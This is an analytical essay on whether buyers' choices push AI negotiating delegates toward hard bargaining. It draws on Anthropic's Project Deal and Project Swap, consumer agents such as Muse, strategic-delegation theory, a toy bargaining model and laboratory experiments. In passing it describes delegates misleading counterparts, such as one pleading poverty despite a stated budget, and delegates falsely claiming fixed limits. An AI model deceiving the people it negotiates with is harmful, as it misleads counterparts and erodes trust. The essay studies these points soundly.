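# Market selection pressure toward hard-bargaining AI delegates

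## Handing a negotiation to an AI, and the claim that buyers reward hard bargainers

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for a person or a firm and can make or accept offers. During 2026 such agents moved from experiments to ordinary phones, where people now use them to argue with internet providers and pursue refunds. One worry is that if buyers keep choosing whichever delegate gets the best terms, hard bargaining may spread from product to product until agreements that would have suited both sides start to fall through. This worry combines a claim about markets with a claim about bargaining, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

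*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, briefly interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. A delegate running on Claude then traded for them without human intervention. One delegate advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. Another offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some work, for about $75. The first offered $55, the second proposed $65, and the first accepted.

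The two employees are the principals, the people the agents negotiate for. Each principal's counterpart is the other party or that party's agent. A side's reservation value is the worst terms it would still prefer to no deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the seller would have accepted as little as $30 for the bike and the buyer would have paid up to $90. The surplus, the total gain the two sides share if they reach a deal, is then $60, and a price of $65 gives the seller $35 of it and the buyer $25. In a parallel run of the market with the same buyer and seller, a smaller Claude model sold the same bike for $38. With the same invented reservation values, that price gives the seller $8 of the $60 and the buyer $52.

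Now suppose that the selling agent had refused to go below $75 and the buying agent had refused to go above $55. The whole $60 would have vanished. That is a breakdown: a negotiation that ends without a deal although one would have benefited both sides. (Where no price suits both, parting without a deal costs nobody anything and doesn't count.)

### Toughness, and three things that look like it

Toughness is a disposition to demand more and concede less than the principal's reservation value requires, at the risk of breakdown. The softest possible delegate accepts any offer that meets the reservation value. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of language models buying and selling consumer goods among themselves, found behavior close to this. Buying agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell under the budget, while agents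 on tighter budgets haggled harder and got bigger reductions. The study also found buying agents with the opposite fault, which kept demanding cuts after the seller had stated its minimum, until the talks deadlocked. If the buyer could afford that minimum, the deadlock is a breakdown in the strict sense, and it can happen without anyone instructing the agent to be tough.

The definition of hard bargaining should include the risk of losing the deal, because an agent that gets good prices without ever endangering the deal is showing capability, or skill at negotiating, such as working out what the other side will pay or knowing when to give way. The $27 difference between the two bike sales came from a change of model, since both agents were acting on the same principal's wishes. Across the items that sold at least twice in Anthropic's market, where the median price was $12, the stronger model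 got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Its users also completed about two more deals each, which would be surprising if their agents got better prices by holding out. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Much of the existing concern about AI negotiators is about capability. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that very frequent negotiation between assistants could benefit people with the best assistants far more than everyone else, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to early evidence that ill-equipped agents lose predictably. These concerns are about who gets the surplus, and they could fully come true even if no negotiation broke down.

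Deception is also separate from toughness. The delegate that bought the bike pleaded poverty ("I ain't got much") after advertising a budget of $100. Its principal had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, which may partly excuse it. Its talk was misleading, but it showed very little toughness and accepted the first counteroffer it received. An agent could also bargain hard without deceiving anyone, by truthfully saying that the bike is worth $90 to its principal and that it will pay $55 or walk away.

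That leaves the delegate that faithfully passes on a demanding principal's wishes. Someone who would rather keep a bike than sell it for under $70 has a high reservation value, and an agent that turns down $65 for that person is doing its job. In data, this delegate is easy to confuse with one that adds toughness of its own. In Project Deal, items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for roughly $6 more. But those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. An asking price isn't a reservation value, so some of those sellers may have been tough themselves, but their delegates added no detectable toughness.

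### What people can use in late 2026

The delegate with the largest known user base is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta said at the launch that Muse could negotiate for users, and gave lowering a bill and selling a car as examples of longer tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. WQCS's December radio report *AI agents can save you money* cites company figures showing that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half. It also describes a retired man in Houston whose agent cancelled one subscription by phone and negotiated another down, saving him a total of about $500 a year.

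Meta's Muse began making phone calls for paying users in November, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* reports that the plans cost $20 or $100 a month and that the agent can call only US businesses, many of which hang up on it. The same article lists rival callers from Google, Genspark, Instinct and CALL-E. Other products focus on bills. In August, the personal finance company Rocket Money (2026) launched Rowan, an agent that renegotiates recurring charges, at first for selected subscribers. People use Fo, an agent from a smaller company called Wajo, to negotiate healthcare costs. Wajo's founder said in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that such systems are "still very hybrid", with human assistants on call to finish the job.

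General-purpose chatbots can do this work too. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, a French report from October 2026, describes how an engineer, AJ Stuyvenberg, had ChatGPT renegotiate his internet plan with Verizon. After a little over an hour of live chat with customer service, the price fell from $94.99 to $69.99 a month, plus a $47.50 credit. Stuyvenberg already had an offer from Comcast for a faster line at $50, so he evidently valued not having to switch enough to pay $20 more a month. A tougher delegate might have held out for $60, but it might also have left him having to change providers.

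CBS News reported that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase bar agents from carrying out transactions for customers. French telecom operators are putting their own AI agents into customer service, and Clubic expects that a customer's agent might sometimes negotiate with the operator's. For now, a customer's agent is often still dealing with a person in a call centre.

The 10 million figure counts people who set up an agent. Meta says that shopping is the most common use, so haggling is presumably a small part of what these agents do. Surveys also show that shoppers' trust drops sharply at checkout, where most would still rather finish the purchase themselves. The market in AI agents is large, but a market in which people choose agents for their bargaining results is, at most, getting started.

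### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the worry runs like this. A vendor is a company that builds or sells AI delegates.

1. Tougher delegates get their principals better results against the products now in use.
2. Buyers can tell, and choose accordingly.
3. Vendors copy, or train toward, what sells.
4. Nothing offsets this.

The first conclusion is that tough delegates become more common. The second and third premises together describe a selection pressure, meaning that one kind of product tends to gain users, imitators or training reward because of the results it gets. This can happen even if no vendor intends it and no buyer wants tough delegates to be widespread.

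The qualification "now in use" matters in the first premise because a habit that works against accommodating counterparts may stop working when they harden. There is some evidence that current agents do badly under pressure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents dealing with institutions. Their scores fell by 7 points when the institution opened with a lowball offer and by 9 when it stonewalled. This supports the premise less than it appears to, because the scores measure how the personal agent did, and a loss for one side needn't be a gain for the other. When stonewalled, the agents also escalated the matter in 56% of episodes, which the institution would presumably want to avoid.

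Many buyers may want something other than a good price, which would weaken the second premise. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists writing on markets with AI agents, describe adoption as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort saved. Stuyvenberg, after saving $347.50 over a year, talked mostly about how pleasant it was to be rid of a pointless chore. But vendors also advertise savings. The head of Instinct says that his agent cancels unneeded subscriptions and then reports the amount saved. If a figure like that came to cover negotiation too, it would push buyers toward tough products, because it would include the discount on each deal that closed but leave out the deals that fell through.

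The third premise requires a way for results to shape later versions of a product, and software has an unusually good one. Rocket Money says that when Rowan runs into an odd cancellation procedure, it works out a solution and deploys it across the entire system. A bargaining tactic could spread the same way as these cancellation fixes, and it would reach every user far faster than habits spread from one human negotiator to another.

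The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, since one strong enough counterweight would make it false. Possible counterweights include reputation, repeated dealings with the same counterpart, vendors with customers on both sides of a negotiation, and shared rules. The bans at Amazon and elsewhere aren't obviously counterweights, because they exclude soft delegates along with tough ones and so shrink the market without favouring either kind.

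Suppose all four premises hold. It still doesn't follow that anyone is worse off overall, and here a further premise has to come in:

5. When tough delegates meet one another, they lose enough deals that principals on both sides end up with less than they had before toughness spread.

In the $60 example, two soft delegates split the surplus and get $30 each. Suppose a tough delegate facing a soft one gets $40 and leaves $20. If two tough delegates always reached a deal, they would also average $30 each and lose only time. If they instead fail to agree one time in four, each principal can expect $22.50. Both are worse off than with two soft delegates, but neither gains by switching alone, because a soft delegate facing a tough one gets only $20. If they fail half the time, each principal can expect only $15 and would do better by switching to a soft delegate. Breakdowns therefore make it harmful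 for everyone to use tough delegates, but if they are frequent enough, they can also stop buyers from favoring those delegates.

Public discussion tends to treat the two conclusions as one. Clubic repeats a Business Insider calculation that if 5% of American car and home policyholders used an agent and got a 10% lower rate, insurers would lose $2.8 billion in premiums a year. That is a transfer, since customers gain what insurers lose. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* also describes a contest over who keeps the savings. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* comes closer to describing a loss for everyone, because it warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. But that arms race could happen without any negotiations breaking down, if both sides paid more and more to reach the same agreements.

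### Who has argued it

In AI safety, the concern began with much larger stakes than an internet bill. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk on avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to reshape society. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) called the danger catastrophic bargaining failure and argued that aligning each system does not sufficiently address it. Around the same time, researchers on cooperation between AI systems similarly distinguished the problem of getting an agent to serve its principal from that of getting the agents of different principals to agree, since a perfectly loyal delegate can still walk away from a good deal.

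The fullest statement about selection comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with dozens of contributors, including Clifton. They use "conflict" for any outcome, in a situation of partly shared interests, that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, so every breakdown counts as conflict. Following standard economic theory, they note that an agent unsure what its counterpart would accept has to weigh the reward of a more favourable demand against the risk of refusal, so the two sides will sometimes make incompatible demands. They add that general advances in AI may not remove such failures, because the failures come from incentives and not from a lack of skill.

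Hammond and colleagues discuss selection in a separate part of the report. Training shapes an agent's dispositions, and so do the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which systems to use, copy or ban. They think it plausible that evolution favoured aggression, vengefulness and similar traits in humans, and that competitive training could favour them in AI systems. They also say that users and developers replacing agents based on their performance after release could become more relevant in future. The claim that people choosing a delegate will favour the toughest bargainer is an inference from reading these passages together.

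The evidence they give on selection is mixed. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies that had done well. Selection pushed different starting populations in different directions. Populations of Claude agents kept cooperating at around 80 to 90%, GPT-4 populations started near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. The models are now old and the game wasn't a negotiation over price, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to whether selection favors tough bargainers.

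The inference also has a weakness in how it assumes buyers judge delegates. Hammond and colleagues expect conflict-prone traits when selection depends on performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. Under that rule, a delegate can improve its standing by wrecking a deal, provided the counterpart loses more. Someone who wants a cheaper internet plan may compare Muse with Instinct, but only on how much money each saves them, and they gain nothing from Verizon's losses. Such buyers have no reason to reward toughness for its own sake, and if lost deals are visible, they have good reason to mark a delegate down for them. The argument therefore depends on whether holding out raises a principal's own average return, with failed deals counted.

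## Why a tough delegate can win a larger share

Holding out can raise a principal's average return, even counting the deals that fail. The gain comes from the other side conceding, which it has reason to do only if it believes the delegate won't.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains the idea with a house sale. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller knows it, so when the buyer swears that he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The seller can see this, and has to choose between selling for $16,000 and keeping the house. The buyer has improved his bargaining position by making his own alternatives worse.

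An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In Schelling's version, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets the house for $16,000, even if the directors would have paid $20,000. The agent needs no skill. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by sending someone less willing to concede than the principal is. In a later passage that Potters and Yang (2019) quote, Schelling wrote that it may be "rational for a rational player to select irrational agents".

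The tactic requires an observable commitment, a disposition that the counterpart can see and that the delegate will not abandon under pressure. Schelling noted that a buyer who makes a commitment the seller doesn't know about gives up flexibility needlessly. He also noted that the tactic can fail if the two sides bargain by letter and each signs a binding demand before the other's arrives, because there is no sale if the demands are incompatible.

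### Managers who don't pursue profit

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models strategic delegation between two competing firms. Each owner wants profit but hires a manager and can tie the manager's pay partly to sales. The managers know each other's contracts when they choose how much to produce. A manager with a sales bonus produces more than one paid only on profit, and the rival manager, expecting this, produces less.

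In an invented example, the market price is 130 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If both managers pursue profit, each firm earns about 1,111. If only one owner picks the best possible contract, which makes the manager ignore five-sixths of production costs, that firm earns 1,250 and its rival earns 625. If both owners set contracts this way, each choosing the best response to the other's, both managers ignore two-thirds of costs and each firm earns 800. Both owners would earn more if neither offered a sales bonus, but neither can gain by dropping it alone.

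The parallel with haggling is imperfect. Customers gain from the extra output, and Fershtman and Judd find the outcome more efficient than ordinary competition between profit-seekers, whereas nobody gains when a negotiation breaks down. The result also depends on how rivals react. When the firms compete on price instead of quantity, an owner wants a soft manager who sets a high price, because the rival will then raise its price too. So toughness helps when the other side responds by backing off. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, state more generally that a distorted belief helps its holder only if the holder sticks to it and the other side adjusts to it.

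### The example market

A small numerical model shows the trade-off in bargaining. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers estimate anything about a real market.

Pairs of principals meet, and the surplus S in each pairing is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Their delegates both know the true reservation values. Each delegate has a fixed toughness, t for one and u for the other, which both can see. A delegate of toughness t acts as if its side needed t more than it does. If a seller would accept as little as $30 for a bike, a selling delegate of toughness 25 acts as if the seller needed $55.

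The surplus that two such delegates leave open for negotiation is S − t − u. If it is negative, they part without a deal. Otherwise they split it evenly, and each principal also keeps the extra amount that its own delegate insisted on. The principal whose delegate has toughness t therefore gets

t + (S − t − u)/2 = (S + t − u)/2.

Suppose a bike is worth $30 to the seller and $90 to the buyer, so the surplus is $60. Two soft delegates would settle on a price of $60. If the seller's delegate has toughness 25 and the buyer's has none, the seller's minimum rises to $55, the delegates split the $35 between $55 and $90, and the price is $72.50. If both have toughness 25, the price returns to $60. If the buyer valued the bike at $70, two delegates with toughness 25 would fail to reach a deal, even though a sale would create a surplus of $40.

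To get the average over all meetings, note that a deal happens only when S lies between t + u and 100. The chance of that is (100 − t − u)/100, and the average surplus in those meetings is (100 + t + u)/2. Putting that average into the payoff formula and multiplying by the chance of a deal gives the principal's expected gain, with every failed deal counting as zero:

G = (100 − t − u)(100 + 3t − u)/400.

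A higher t shrinks the first bracket, because fewer deals close, and raises the second, because each deal pays more. The best compromise comes where the derivative with respect to t is zero, at 200 − 6t − 2u = 0, which gives

t = (100 − u)/3.

The best toughness is about 33 against a completely soft delegate and 25 against a delegate of toughness 25. When both delegates have toughness 25, neither principal can do better by changing only their own delegate's toughness, so this is the market's equilibrium. The table gives the expected gain per meeting, with your own principal's gain first.

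| | Counterpart's toughness 0 | Counterpart's toughness 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Own toughness 0 | 25 and 25 | 14.1 and 32.8 |
| Own toughness 25 | 32.8 and 14.1 | 18.75 and 18.75 |

Toughness does well against a soft counterpart because the deals it destroys are small. A delegate of toughness 25 adds 12.5 to its principal's gain in three-quarters of meetings, which raises the average gain by about 9.4. In the other quarter, the deal fails and the principal loses half of a surplus below 25, which lowers the average gain by about 1.6. When both delegates are tough, half of all possible deals fail. These are again the smaller ones, so the combined gain falls by only a quarter, from 50 to 37.5.

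Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, reached a similar result for a class of bargaining procedures. An opponent who observes a bargainer's toughness adjusts to it, which can raise the tough bargainer's real payoff. Moderate toughness survives in the evolving populations they model.

The breakdowns also depend on the delegate being equally tough whatever the size of the deal. One that softened when the surplus was small would lose far fewer deals. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites theoretical models in which both sides know exactly how much a side would lose by backing down. In those models, bargaining ends efficiently, and commitment typically changes only who gets what. Explaining why a tough delegate wins a larger share therefore takes fewer assumptions than explaining why deals fail.

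### When the counterpart can't see it

Suppose now that the counterpart cannot detect toughness, so it takes the delegate for an ordinary one and offers an even split, S/2. A delegate of toughness 25 still insists on at least 25, so it refuses whenever S is below 50. One hidden tough delegate therefore prevents as many deals as two visible ones. When it does accept, it gets S/2, the same as a soft delegate would. Its principal's expected gain falls from 25 to 18.75. In general, hidden toughness of t reduces the principal's expected gain by t²/100 per meeting, so the best amount of hidden toughness is zero.

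Real counterparts will often recognise toughness only some of the time. If a soft counterpart recognises it with probability p and otherwise offers an even split, toughness of 25 beats softness only when p is above four-ninths, or about 44%. At 50%, the tough delegate's principal averages 25.8, a gain that hardly justifies the effort.

Announcing that a delegate is tough doesn't help the principal if the counterpart can't check. The economist Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a contract between principal and agent has no value as a commitment if the other side can't observe it. In the example market, if the counterpart believes the delegate has a toughness of 25, a delegate that really has it earns 32.8, while one that only pretends, and quietly proposes an even split on the small deals it claims to refuse, earns 34.4. Every principal would therefore prefer to announce a tough delegate and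 send a pretender, so the counterpart has no reason to believe the announcement.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found a parallel result for evolving preferences. When players cannot see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, meaning that each player's action gives the best real payoff available against the other's, so a bias gives no advantage. But they also found that when players see preferences perfectly, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which counts against the worry about AI delegates. Their model allows any preference to appear, including one that cooperates with its own kind and treats everybody else as before, whereas the example market allows only a single number t. Delegates that could recognise each other's toughness might also be able to recognise a partner worth being soft with.

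Hidden toughness can still help an agent when the counterpart doesn't know how much the other side needs. An agent that turns down $65 for a bike might be stubborn, or it might represent someone who would rather keep the bike. The buyer may raise the offer in either case, because they believe the agent won't accept $65. Fershtman and Kalai showed in 1997 that unobserved delegation can change the outcome of a simple bargaining game under some conditions, as *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) recounts. But hidden toughness is less reliable than visible toughness because it depends on the counterpart's uncertainty.

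### Experiments with human agents

Most tests of these ideas use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with little or nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, let players use delegates in this game. The principal set the delegate's pay for each possible result, and the experimenters supplied that money on top of the sum at stake. The experimenters tested delegates on either side, and made delegation optional for some proposers and compulsory for others.

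According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, a delegate whose incentives the other side could observe helped whichever party sent it. But Fershtman and Gneezy found that when proposers couldn't observe those incentives, a responder who sent a delegate ended up with a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept harsh offers. Hiding a tough delegate does less harm in the example market, where it still receives ordinary offers.

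Proposers also got a larger share by using a delegate, and commitment can't explain this, since an ultimatum offer is final whoever makes it. *Lying about Delegation* (Sutan and Vranceanu) suggests that responders could no longer blame the proposer for an unfair offer, or were reluctant to punish the delegate. People may be less reluctant to punish software, so this part of the advantage could well disappear with AI delegates.

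Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, found the opposite for proposers. When principals had to hire agents from a competitive market, the agents' offers were significantly more generous than the principals' own. The experimenters attributed the conflict with earlier studies partly to responders' power to reject offers and partly to how the agents' contracts worked. The result counts against the worry that markets will select for tough AI delegates, because choosing an AI product is more like hiring from competing agents than like setting a single delegate's pay.

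An experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) comes closest to testing a delegate with a fixed price limit. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports that principals set a binding limit and their agents then haggled for a period. Negotiations ended in impasse 6% of the time when the principals met face to face, and roughly 15% of the time when one side sent an agent with a single set of instructions. The price limits caused the impasses. Whether the agent earned a flat fee or a commission made little difference, because principals who paid a flat fee set tighter limits to compensate. This is good evidence that rigid instructions can prevent deals even when nobody chose the agent for its stubbornness.

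But people with a perfect commitment device don't necessarily exploit it. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a visible, irrevocable commitment to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should demand 10 euros and get them, but actual responders committed to about half or a little more. When both sides could commit at the same moment, the situation that worried Schelling, their demands clustered even more tightly around an even split, and in late rounds almost no money was lost. In the ordinary ultimatum game, without commitments, pairs kept losing money to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. A delegate ordered to save as much money as possible might lack both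 motives.

Fershtman and Judd's theory of how owners pay managers has done no better in the laboratory. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners could choose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. They rarely chose the bonus, though the theory recommends it. They were right not to, because managers with unequal contracts didn't play as the theory predicts, and a visible commitment is of little use if the other side doesn't back off.

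### Can an AI product make itself believed?

A counterpart can most easily learn which product it is dealing with. Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers know each other's contracts, arguing that contracts change rarely, so repeated play would reveal them. A popular AI model's toughness could be easier to learn than most managers' contracts, because a company can learn how the model behaves from thousands of other customers. But a vendor can change the model's behavior in an update, and knowing the product doesn't reveal what a particular user has told it to do. A counterpart that recognizes a tough delegate also may not concede. Many businesses hang up on Meta's Muse, which is not backing off in the sense the theory requires.

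Vendors could do more by publishing a setting, such as one that makes a buying agent state a maximum price at the start, never exceed it, and give its user no way to change it until the next day. That would be very close to Schelling's board of directors. The counterpart would still need proof that the setting was on in this negotiation, perhaps a confirmation directly from the vendor. The user would also need to want the setting, and someone who asked for a cheaper internet plan may not be pleased to learn that the agent turned down a good one to follow a rule.

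Private instructions have the opposite problem. A system prompt is text that a model receives before the conversation begins, and the other side normally never sees it. A user or vendor who writes "bargain aggressively" there has written an unobservable contract of the kind Katz discussed. The counterpart has to guess the instructions, and if it expects AI agents to be agreeable, it may make low offers like those Fershtman and Gneezy's responders received. This could explain why such requests had no detectable effect in Anthropic's Project Deal, but other explanations fit equally well, such as agents ignoring the request.

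A delegate can also claim that its limit is fixed. It can say this whether or not it is true, so in theory a counterpart with opposed interests should disregard the claim, but people don't disregard it completely. Sutan and Vranceanu ran an experiment with 255 participants in which a proposer could choose the split and falsely say that a third party had chosen it. The responder received either 30 or 80 units out of 200 and couldn't check the story. If the responder accepted, a proposer who lied kept 160 units, while one who admitted making the decision kept 120. A substantial number lied, and they earned more on average than proposers could when the rules forbade lying. Responders accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie about delegation.

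The lie in that experiment was about who made the decision, not how firm it was, but the reason it worked probably applies to both. Sutan and Vranceanu explain that enough proposers told the truth for the message to carry some information. An AI delegate that claimed a fixed limit in every negotiation would lose that credibility, particularly with a company that handles thousands of its calls and can see how often the limit changes.

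Consumer products seem least likely to meet the condition that the principal stays out of the negotiation. A person whose agent is holding out for $55 can usually call the other side and accept $65. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the bet over the house, since the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. In the example market, if the counterpart knows that the principal will always step in before the negotiation fails, it can ignore the delegate's toughness and wait for an even split. The principal and the counterpart are then both back at 25. The principal's ability to relent removes the advantage of toughness, but it also prevents breakdowns. Services that keep human assistants on call to finish a negotiation may work partly in this way.

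Not all the evidence supports this. In another version of the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, principals could consult their agents four times during the bargaining, and the side with the agent got an even bigger share, so consultation evidently has benefits that offset any loss of commitment. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a principal who can hand a negotiation to a biased agent with better information. Using the agent can benefit the principal, but in some equilibria the two sides agree only after a wasteful delay. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta derives commitment from the cost of conceding and finds that bargainers who know each other well enough to renegotiate agree immediately.

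A user's inattention could also serve as a commitment. Schelling observed that a bargainer gains from being unreachable, as long as the other side knows it. Someone who hands an internet bill to an agent and doesn't check on it until the next day is unreachable. The provider has to settle with the agent or lose the customer, but it will realize this only if it has some way of knowing that the user won't step in.

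## What experiments with AI negotiators show about tough instructions

The easiest way to get a tougher delegate is to ask for one. In the interviews before Anthropic's Project Deal, one employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another wanted the coworkers he was trading with to think of him as nice. If the first premise is right and tougher delegates get better results against the products now in use, the first employee's delegate should have done better.

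Anthropic put these wishes into each delegate's system prompt. In the market whose trades people honoured, the 69 delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market with the same people and goods. Across all four, sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more or less likely to sell an item. They got $6 more per sale, but their higher asking prices explained all but about $1 of that, and the remaining $1 could easily be chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also easily be chance.

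These results seem to count against the premise, but the estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly $4 either way on the buyers' figure, so aggressive instructions might have saved buyers as much as $3 per item or cost them as much as $4. A stronger model saved buyers $2.45, and the experiment can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved them just as much. The estimate for the chance of selling an item has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

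People also asked for aggressive bargaining themselves rather than being assigned to it by Anthropic, and Claude judged afterwards from the interview transcripts who had asked. Those people may have owned better things or valued them more, which makes the adjustment for asking prices hard to interpret. The adjustment shows that the instruction added little to the price the principal had already named, but it doesn't show whether naming a high price, a large part of hard bargaining, is profitable.

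The delegates might also have ignored the request to bargain hard. Anthropic doubts this, because the delegates followed other instructions faithfully, including the one to talk like a cowboy. But a model can talk like a cowboy without changing which offers it accepts.

### A market where the instruction changed behaviour

In Project Swap, Anthropic chose the instructions itself. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their delegates then traded the books with one another. Clubic reports that 201 people took part, and that Anthropic told half of the delegates to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone left with a book.

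This instruction affected the delegates' behavior. According to Clubic, the cooperative ones accepted a book lower on their principal's list twice as often as the ruthless ones. But ruthlessness improved a delegate's score by only 0.02 points, while using a stronger model improved it by 0.12.

The 0.02 is still a gain, so someone who cared only about their own book would choose the ruthless delegate. But the score came from Claude's ranking of the books, not the person's own. When participants ranked ten books themselves, Claude's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. A book that Claude ranked higher could therefore quite often be one its new owner liked less, so it makes little sense for a delegate to hold out for it. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because delegates knew too little about their principals, and much less because of how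 they traded.

Swapping books also differs from haggling because there is no price to negotiate. A ruthless delegate can refuse a swap, but it can't get an extra $5 out of one both sides will accept. This removes the most obvious way to benefit from being tough, so we probably can't infer much about internet bills from the 0.02.

### What a stronger model does differently

In Project Deal, a delegate running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. In another copy of the market, a delegate running on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

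The Opus delegate that opened at $60 instead of $40 seems to have had a better idea of what the ruby would fetch. Its higher opening price could be mistaken for toughness, but toughness, as defined here, puts deals at risk, and there is no sign that the Opus delegates lost sales. An item that Opus offered was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Anyone who studies successful delegates and notices that they open high could easily conclude that toughness works, when the skill lies in knowing how high to open.

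The evidence on models is also better than the evidence on instructions. In two of the four markets, each person's delegate was randomly assigned to run on Opus or Haiku, so Anthropic could compare 44 items that Opus sold in one market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Only completed sales have a price, so if Opus was better at finding promising buyers, the comparison may overstate how well it haggled with them.

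The benefit depends on the other side's delegate. A stronger model raised prices as a seller about as much as it lowered them as a buyer, so the two effects nearly cancel if both sides upgrade. Two equally tough delegates in the example market also end up with an even split, but many of their negotiations end without a deal. Opus users, by contrast, completed more deals than Haiku users.

This weakens the argument that the market will select for hard bargaining. In Project Swap, a better model improved results six times as much as ruthlessness did. If buyers reward results, the market would therefore mostly select for capability, and skill on both sides doesn't cause good deals to fail.

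The comparison overstates how much capability matters, though, because Haiku was Anthropic's smallest model and Opus its best. Rival products at the same price may run on models of nearly equal strength, so even a small gain from ruthlessness might determine which one a buyer chooses. Toughness may therefore matter most in a mature market, where vendors' models have become similarly capable.

Other research suggests that instructions can matter a good deal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that people's demographics and personality explained a substantial part of how their agents fared, although the agents had no access to those characteristics. They also found large differences in what they call machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what you want. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with theirs. The two can be reconciled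 if good instructions work mostly by telling the agent what its principal values, which someone could do very well without asking it to be aggressive.

### Friendly delegates close more deals on slightly worse terms

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised at MIT in which every delegate ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Using a single model removed the differences between models that most experiments on instructions have to deal with. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote the instructions. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, and then had five days to refine their prompts for the final round.

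In the final round, every delegate negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The chair sale involved only a price, while the other two involved several terms. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Clubic reports that Vaccaro has since analysed more than 180,000 in total.

To measure warmth, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side's needs. One researcher independently rated some of the prompts as a check. Because a prompt can ask for both warmth and dominance, which is roughly assertiveness, they estimated the two effects in the same regression to separate them.

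Warm delegates reached more deals in every kind of case and left their counterparts more satisfied. In cases with several terms, they also earned more for themselves and created more value for both sides combined. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm delegates earned less and dominant ones claimed more. Warm delegates therefore benefited mostly from having fewer failed negotiations, which more than made up for the worse terms.

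The warm delegates' worse terms may partly reflect the exclusion of failed negotiations from the average. Suppose a warm delegate and a cold one both face a stubborn counterpart, and the warm one gets a poor deal while the cold one gets none. The poor deal lowers the warm delegate's average, but the cold delegate's failure isn't counted in its own. The warm delegate would then look worse on closed deals even if it got the same terms as the cold one whenever both reached a deal. The same bias would make dominant delegates look better if more of their negotiations fail, so the results for closed deals are weaker evidence about the first premise than they seem.

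A delegate can also be warm and tough at the same time. It can ask about the other side's children and still refuse to go above $55. So the competition shows that a cold manner leads to fewer deals, but it doesn't show how well a delegate would do if it were friendly and refused to budge.

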